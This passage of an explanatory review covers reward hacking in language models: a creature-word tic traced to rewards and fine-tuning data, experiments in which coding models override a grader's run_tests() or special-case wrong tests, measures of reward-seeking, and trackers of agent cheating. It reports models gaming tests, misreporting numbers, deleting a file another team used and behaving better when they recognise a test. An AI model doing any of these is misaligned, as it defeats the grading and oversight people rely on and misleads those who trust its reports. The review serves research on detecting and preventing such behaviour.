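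OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The data therefore contained the material the loop would need. But OpenAI doesn't report a rate or a matching count for an earlier model's data, so we can't tell whether goblins had become more common in the fine-tuning data. It also doesn't report how many of the examples came from Nerdy training.

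GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. This is the strongest evidence that the Nerdy prompt was not the sole cause. The result would also be expected from the loop, since a model that imitates examples full of goblins should mention goblins without the Nerdy prompt.

Several other explanations predict the same increase. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use and directly influenced the new model. A different reward may have favored creatures all along. Users who missed the Nerdy personality may have asked for something similar in their own instructions. One commenter on the LessWrong post had requested a wry sense of humor and saw goblins every other turn after telling GPT-5.5 that they liked them.

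In the blog post *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici suggests another loop, in which users imitate the model's style and feed it back. Bogdanovici also criticizes OpenAI for leaving out absolute rates, confidence intervals, a breakdown by type of task, and any estimate of how much the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data each contributed. The last omission matters most for the causal claim.

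### Separating the two repairs

OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. A drop in goblins afterward would not show which change was responsible, as with the bundled changes in the GPT-4o update. GPT-5.5 was already trained, so OpenAI added the instruction to Codex's prompt. PC Gamer fairly called that a band-aid. Any test of the other two repairs should leave the instruction out so that it doesn't hide their effects.

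The missing experiment would train four models from the same checkpoint, with the reward kept or removed and the data filtered or unfiltered. The outcome would be the rate of creature metaphors on a fixed set of ordinary prompts, without the Nerdy prompt. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Run | Reward responsible | Data responsible | Either is enough | Both are needed | Another cause |
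|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reward, unfiltered data | High | High | High | High | High |
| Remove reward, unfiltered data | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Keep reward, filtered data | High | Low | High | Low | High |
| Remove reward, filtered data | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |

Real results would probably fall between high and low, so each run would need several seeds. Filtering also removes whole responses that may be unusually playful, so a drop in goblins could come from a generally more serious dataset. Replacing only the creature metaphors with plain wording would rule this out. The researchers should also count other playful words, because Bogdanovici expects a model without goblins to adopt another stylistic marker, and researchers who counted only "goblin" would mistake that for success.

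These four runs would underestimate the reward's role if the loop is real. Their unfiltered data would contain goblin mentions that an earlier model produced because of the Nerdy reward, so even the run on that data without the reward would show some of the reward's effects. Measuring the full effect would require training the earlier model with and without the Nerdy reward, generating fine-tuning examples with each version, and training a successor on each set without the reward. If only the successor of the rewarded model mentioned goblins, the habit must have passed through the data.

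## Coding models that game their tests

OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the reward it blamed for the goblins. That experiment is easy to run for coding models because researchers can write the grader themselves. A coding model can earn its reward without solving the problem, for example by tampering with the tests or writing a program that recognizes the test inputs. The usual explanation is a faulty grader, a form of misspecification that researchers can test for by adding a loophole to a sound grader and then removing it.

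### Opening and closing a loophole

Ariahw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, tried both. They used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming. The grader checked each solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`, which contained the test cases. With the loophole open, a solution could define its own `run_tests()`, which replaced the grader's version. The prompt briefly mentioned the function but didn't say that a solution could replace it.

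A response counted as a hack if it passed its own version of the function but failed the real tests, so the outcome measure was separate from the reward.

| Training | Responses that were hacks |
|---|---|
| None | At most 0.09% |
| Loophole closed | About 0% |
| Loophole open | About 79% |
| Loophole open, hacks penalized | About 0% |
| Loophole open, hacks left out of the updates | 0.9% |

The model typically found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. Another 14 percent of its responses solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway. In some runs, these responses became less common toward the end as the model stopped giving correct solutions.

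The runs with the loophole closed also left the function's name out of the prompt, so they differed from the others in two ways. The penalty runs avoid this problem because they kept both the prompt and the loophole. In those runs, a monitor recognized every hack, and the penalty kept hacking from increasing the reward. Hacking stayed near zero, so mentioning the function wasn't enough to cause it, and hacking had to be rewarded to reach anything like 79 percent.

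The model might also have written its own tests because it misunderstood the prompt. In single runs with clearer prompts, it still learned to hack, although the hacking rate fell to about 21 percent with one prompt meant to make clear that the function should raise an error when a test fails. The main result also seems easy to reproduce, since an outside user of the code wrote on the project's funding page, Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, that it replicates.

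The 0.9 percent in the last row is small, but it surprised the researchers because no hack had contributed to training. Correct solutions that replaced the function didn't count as hacks, so they still earned their reward, and the model replaced the function more often. When it did so and got the problem wrong, the response counted as a hack.

With less accurate monitors, results varied widely between runs. When the monitor used to apply the penalty was right 90 percent of the time, the hacking rate averaged 15 percent across runs, but only one run had learned to hack. Across all monitors, most runs either avoided hacking or reached rates of 40 to 60 percent. Someone who tested a repair with a single run could easily conclude that it worked perfectly or not at all.

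An open loophole doesn't always lead to hacking, though. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* prevents it without changing the reward or the environment. A language model assigns probabilities to the tokens of its prompt as well as its response, and the method adds a KL penalty that keeps the prompt probabilities close to the reference model's. On three tasks, hack rates stayed under 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent in ordinary training. The loophole was present in both cases, so how training changed the model's processing of the prompt must also have mattered.

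The starting model also affects how readily a model learns to hack. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Naming `run_tests()` in the prompt may therefore have helped Qwen3 find the loophole so quickly in the earlier experiment. After fine-tuning on some exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used new ones much more readily than Qwen models did.

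### Hacking learned from honest solutions

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to make GPT-4o-mini hack by training it only on honest solutions. They gave it simple coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by special-casing it, which means recognizing the test's inputs and returning the wrong answer.

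To generate the training data, Azarbal and colleagues told the model in a system prompt to make its code pass every test, special-casing incorrect tests if necessary, or it wouldn't be rewarded. A judge model classified 28 percent of the resulting solutions as hacks. The researchers then sampled ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any remaining hacks. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed, which left just 146 examples.

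They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways. Standard training kept each example's prompt, which encouraged hacking, and the model hacked less afterward. "Re-contextualized" training, as they call it, removed the encouragement from the prompt but kept the response, and the model then hacked significantly more often than before on new problems from the same source.

Azarbal and colleagues think the difference comes from the reasoning before the final answers. The answers themselves can't explain it, because both versions used the same honest data. In the filtered data, 50 percent of the reasoning traces mention the test cases, 32 percent state an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent point out that a test is wrong. When the model trains on such reasoning without the prompt that caused it, it learns to think about the tests even when nobody has encouraged it to pass them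 at any cost.

Some invented numbers show how honest examples could have this effect. Suppose a model considers special-casing in 10 percent of its responses and does it in 40 percent of those, for a hack rate of 4 percent. After training on examples that consider special-casing half the time but never do it, the model might consider it in 50 percent of its responses and do it in 20 percent of those, which would raise the hack rate to 10 percent. But if the model had originally considered special-casing in 60 percent of its responses, and still done it in 40 percent of those, the same training would have lowered its hack rate from 24 percent to 10 percent.

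The results for other models fit this pattern. GPT-4o hacked more after Azarbal and colleagues trained it on the examples from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hack rates, hacked less. Every model still hacked more after re-contextualized training than after standard training.

These models also help test a rival explanation, *subliminal learning*, where a model picks up a trait from another model's text through patterns unrelated to the text's meaning. The effect carried over to models with a different base, which shouldn't have happened if subliminal learning were the main cause. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

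Training on the code without the reasoning would test the explanation more directly. If hacking still increased, the reasoning could not be the whole cause. A reader suggested this control, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable. Mistakes by the judge are a less likely explanation, because the researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version where the model picked between an honest program and a special-cased one.

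The post also reports that re-contextualized training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks alone. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because standard training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, so the model could have learned to hack mainly when told to. The fairer comparison is with training on hacks with the encouragement removed, which produced the most hacking.

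A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reverses the prompts. The model generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and is then trained on them with a prompt that permits it. This prevented models from learning to special-case incorrect tests or overwrite evaluation functions, even though these hacks still earned more reward. Because reversing the suspected cause reversed the effect, this is good evidence that the difference between the two prompts matters.

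Whether the original experiment shows hacking without a faulty grader depends on what the grader was supposed to judge. The filter correctly classified every final answer but ignored the reasoning, so it was misspecified only if the designers also wanted the model not to think about special-casing. Azarbal and colleagues say that swapping prompts is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, so the result is best read as showing that grading answers accurately isn't always enough to prevent hacking.

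### What a model believes its grader rewards

A model that games its tests may have learned only a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. Or it may adjust its behavior to whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research.

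The distinction matters when choosing a fix. Preventing the model from skipping tests would stop that particular hack, but a reward-seeking model could find another way to get the reward. Reward-seeking doesn't always lead to hacking, because a model that predicts its grader will reward honest work may do honest work.

In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But models don't always write down the beliefs they act on, so their written reasoning is a poor way to measure how common this behavior is. Models may also distrust claims in a prompt about the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers,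 written as though a chosen claim were true.

Teaching the model one belief wouldn't be enough to show why its behavior changed. Suppose the documents say that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact alternative to for-loops in Python, and the model starts using list comprehensions more often. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like them, or it may use them more simply because it recently read so much about them.

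To separate these possibilities, the researchers made the grader disagree with another authority. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature *f* and the other authority prefers its opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU regulation. The measure is

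$$\text{Grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G_f$ means that the grader prefers *f*, and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other authority prefers the opposite. The rate is how often the model uses *f* rather than its opposite. The following invented rates show what different models would do:

| Model's tendency | Grader prefers comprehensions | Grader prefers loops | Grader gap (points) |
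|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 |
| Follows the other authority | 30% | 80% | −50 |
| Always liked comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Gives both authorities equal weight | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Both copies read about both features, so greater familiarity with one feature can't produce a gap. As the last row shows, the gap measures only the grader's influence relative to the other authority's, so the grader's preferences could strongly influence a model even when its gap is zero.

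Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run at OpenAI that included no safety training. For three coding-style features, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat and near zero. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more sensitive to the grader's preferences.

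Another explanation is that later checkpoints absorb the documents better. Suppose the grader's preference shifts an early checkpoint's behavior by 30 points, and the user's and leadership's preferences each shift it by 10. The grader gap is then 20 points, and the gap between user and leadership is zero. If a later checkpoint responds twice as strongly to everything in the documents, the grader gap doubles to 40 and the other gap stays at zero. Checking how firmly each checkpoint holds the new beliefs would help rule this out.

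The researchers also tested honesty with two evaluations. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't complete the task without it. In the other, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The documents said either that graders reward completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. Switching between the two versions changed the early checkpoint's behavior little and the late one's a lot. A late checkpoint that keeps its promises in an ordinary evaluation may therefore do so because it thinks the grader rewards honesty.

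To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to hack. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap on list comprehensions from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood judged to have internalized hacking less. Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the authority it had learned to please.

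These checks suggest that the measure works, although two hacking models are too few to show how closely it tracks hacking in general. Even the unmodified gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points, so a positive gap doesn't mean that a model will hack. The trend in the o3 run also doesn't show that faulty graders caused the reward-seeking. Correct graders might encourage it too, since a model that works out what they reward will score well. A matching run with the known loopholes closed would show how much difference they made.

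The same method could reveal what Qwen3 learned in the loophole experiment. A model that replaces `run_tests()` even when its solution is correct may be following a fixed habit, or it may be replacing the tests in case its solution is wrong. If it is following a fixed habit, teaching it that graders penalize replaced tests should have little effect on that behavior.

### A larger change of direction

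Højmark and colleagues changed a suspected cause and measured the result. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, start instead from a difference between a run that hacked and one that didn't. They argue that hacking arises when a model's updates drift away from a stable direction, and that this drift is a more fundamental cause than an imperfect reward.

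In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on math problems with a loophole in the prompt. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition of the total change since the start of training, $\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$, gave the output direction in which the matrix had changed most. This direction was compared between steps 20 and 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction stayed the same, and 0 means the two are perpendicular. In the clean run, the average similarity was around 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix. In the hacking run, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it was below 0.1.

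This is a correlation from one pair of runs, and its timing makes the causal claim harder to support. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward leveled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the model learned to hack between the two measurements. Switching from solving problems to exploiting a loophole should require different updates, so the change of direction could be a consequence of hacking.

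Deng and colleagues did also try an intervention. They first trained briefly on clean data to find *K* trusted directions, the columns of a matrix *U*. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient *G* with

$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

which keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions. The matrix Λ gives each direction a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

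| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

An epoch is one pass through the training problems. The gradient penalty had worked well for Ackermann and colleagues in summarization, but here it only delayed the collapse. Projection did much better, so restricting the updates helped.

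It's less clear that keeping the right direction was the reason. Projection limits learning to a few directions, and any tight limit might make a new behavior harder to learn. Projection also shrinks the gradient. With ten directions, the average weight is 0.1, which would slow training unless the optimizer rescales its steps. The method also uses clean training data that ordinary training didn't have.

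A fair test would project the updates onto the same number of random directions as trusted ones, keep the updates the same size, and give every run the same clean data. If random directions delayed hacking just as long, the delay would not depend on the trusted directions in particular. Researchers could also leave the loophole open but unrewarded, then rotate the updates as far as they turned in the hacking run. If the model didn't start hacking, a change of direction alone would not be enough to cause hacking.

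### How often current models cheat

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, December 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The primary source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which measures how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

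The table combines rates from the tracker's own page with those that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports from it:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

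The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences may be. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. The test covers behavior other than gaming a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a file that another team was still using. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

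Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. Starting the prompt with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior lowered that rate to 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent.

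Low scores for the newest models could therefore partly reflect an ability to recognize tests. But the added line has the same weakness as teaching a single belief, because a model might interpret it as a request to behave well. A contrastive version would use two prompts, one where the benchmark rewards shortcuts but the user forbids them, and another where the benchmark penalizes shortcuts but the user allows them.

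Recognizing a hack is also difficult for the people running the test. At first, peralice thought the grader had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's honest solutions, but found on closer reading that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants hacks in terminal and coding tasks so that a program can detect them without human inspection or a judge model. This makes the count of planted hacks reliable, but an agent could still find a hack that nobody planted.
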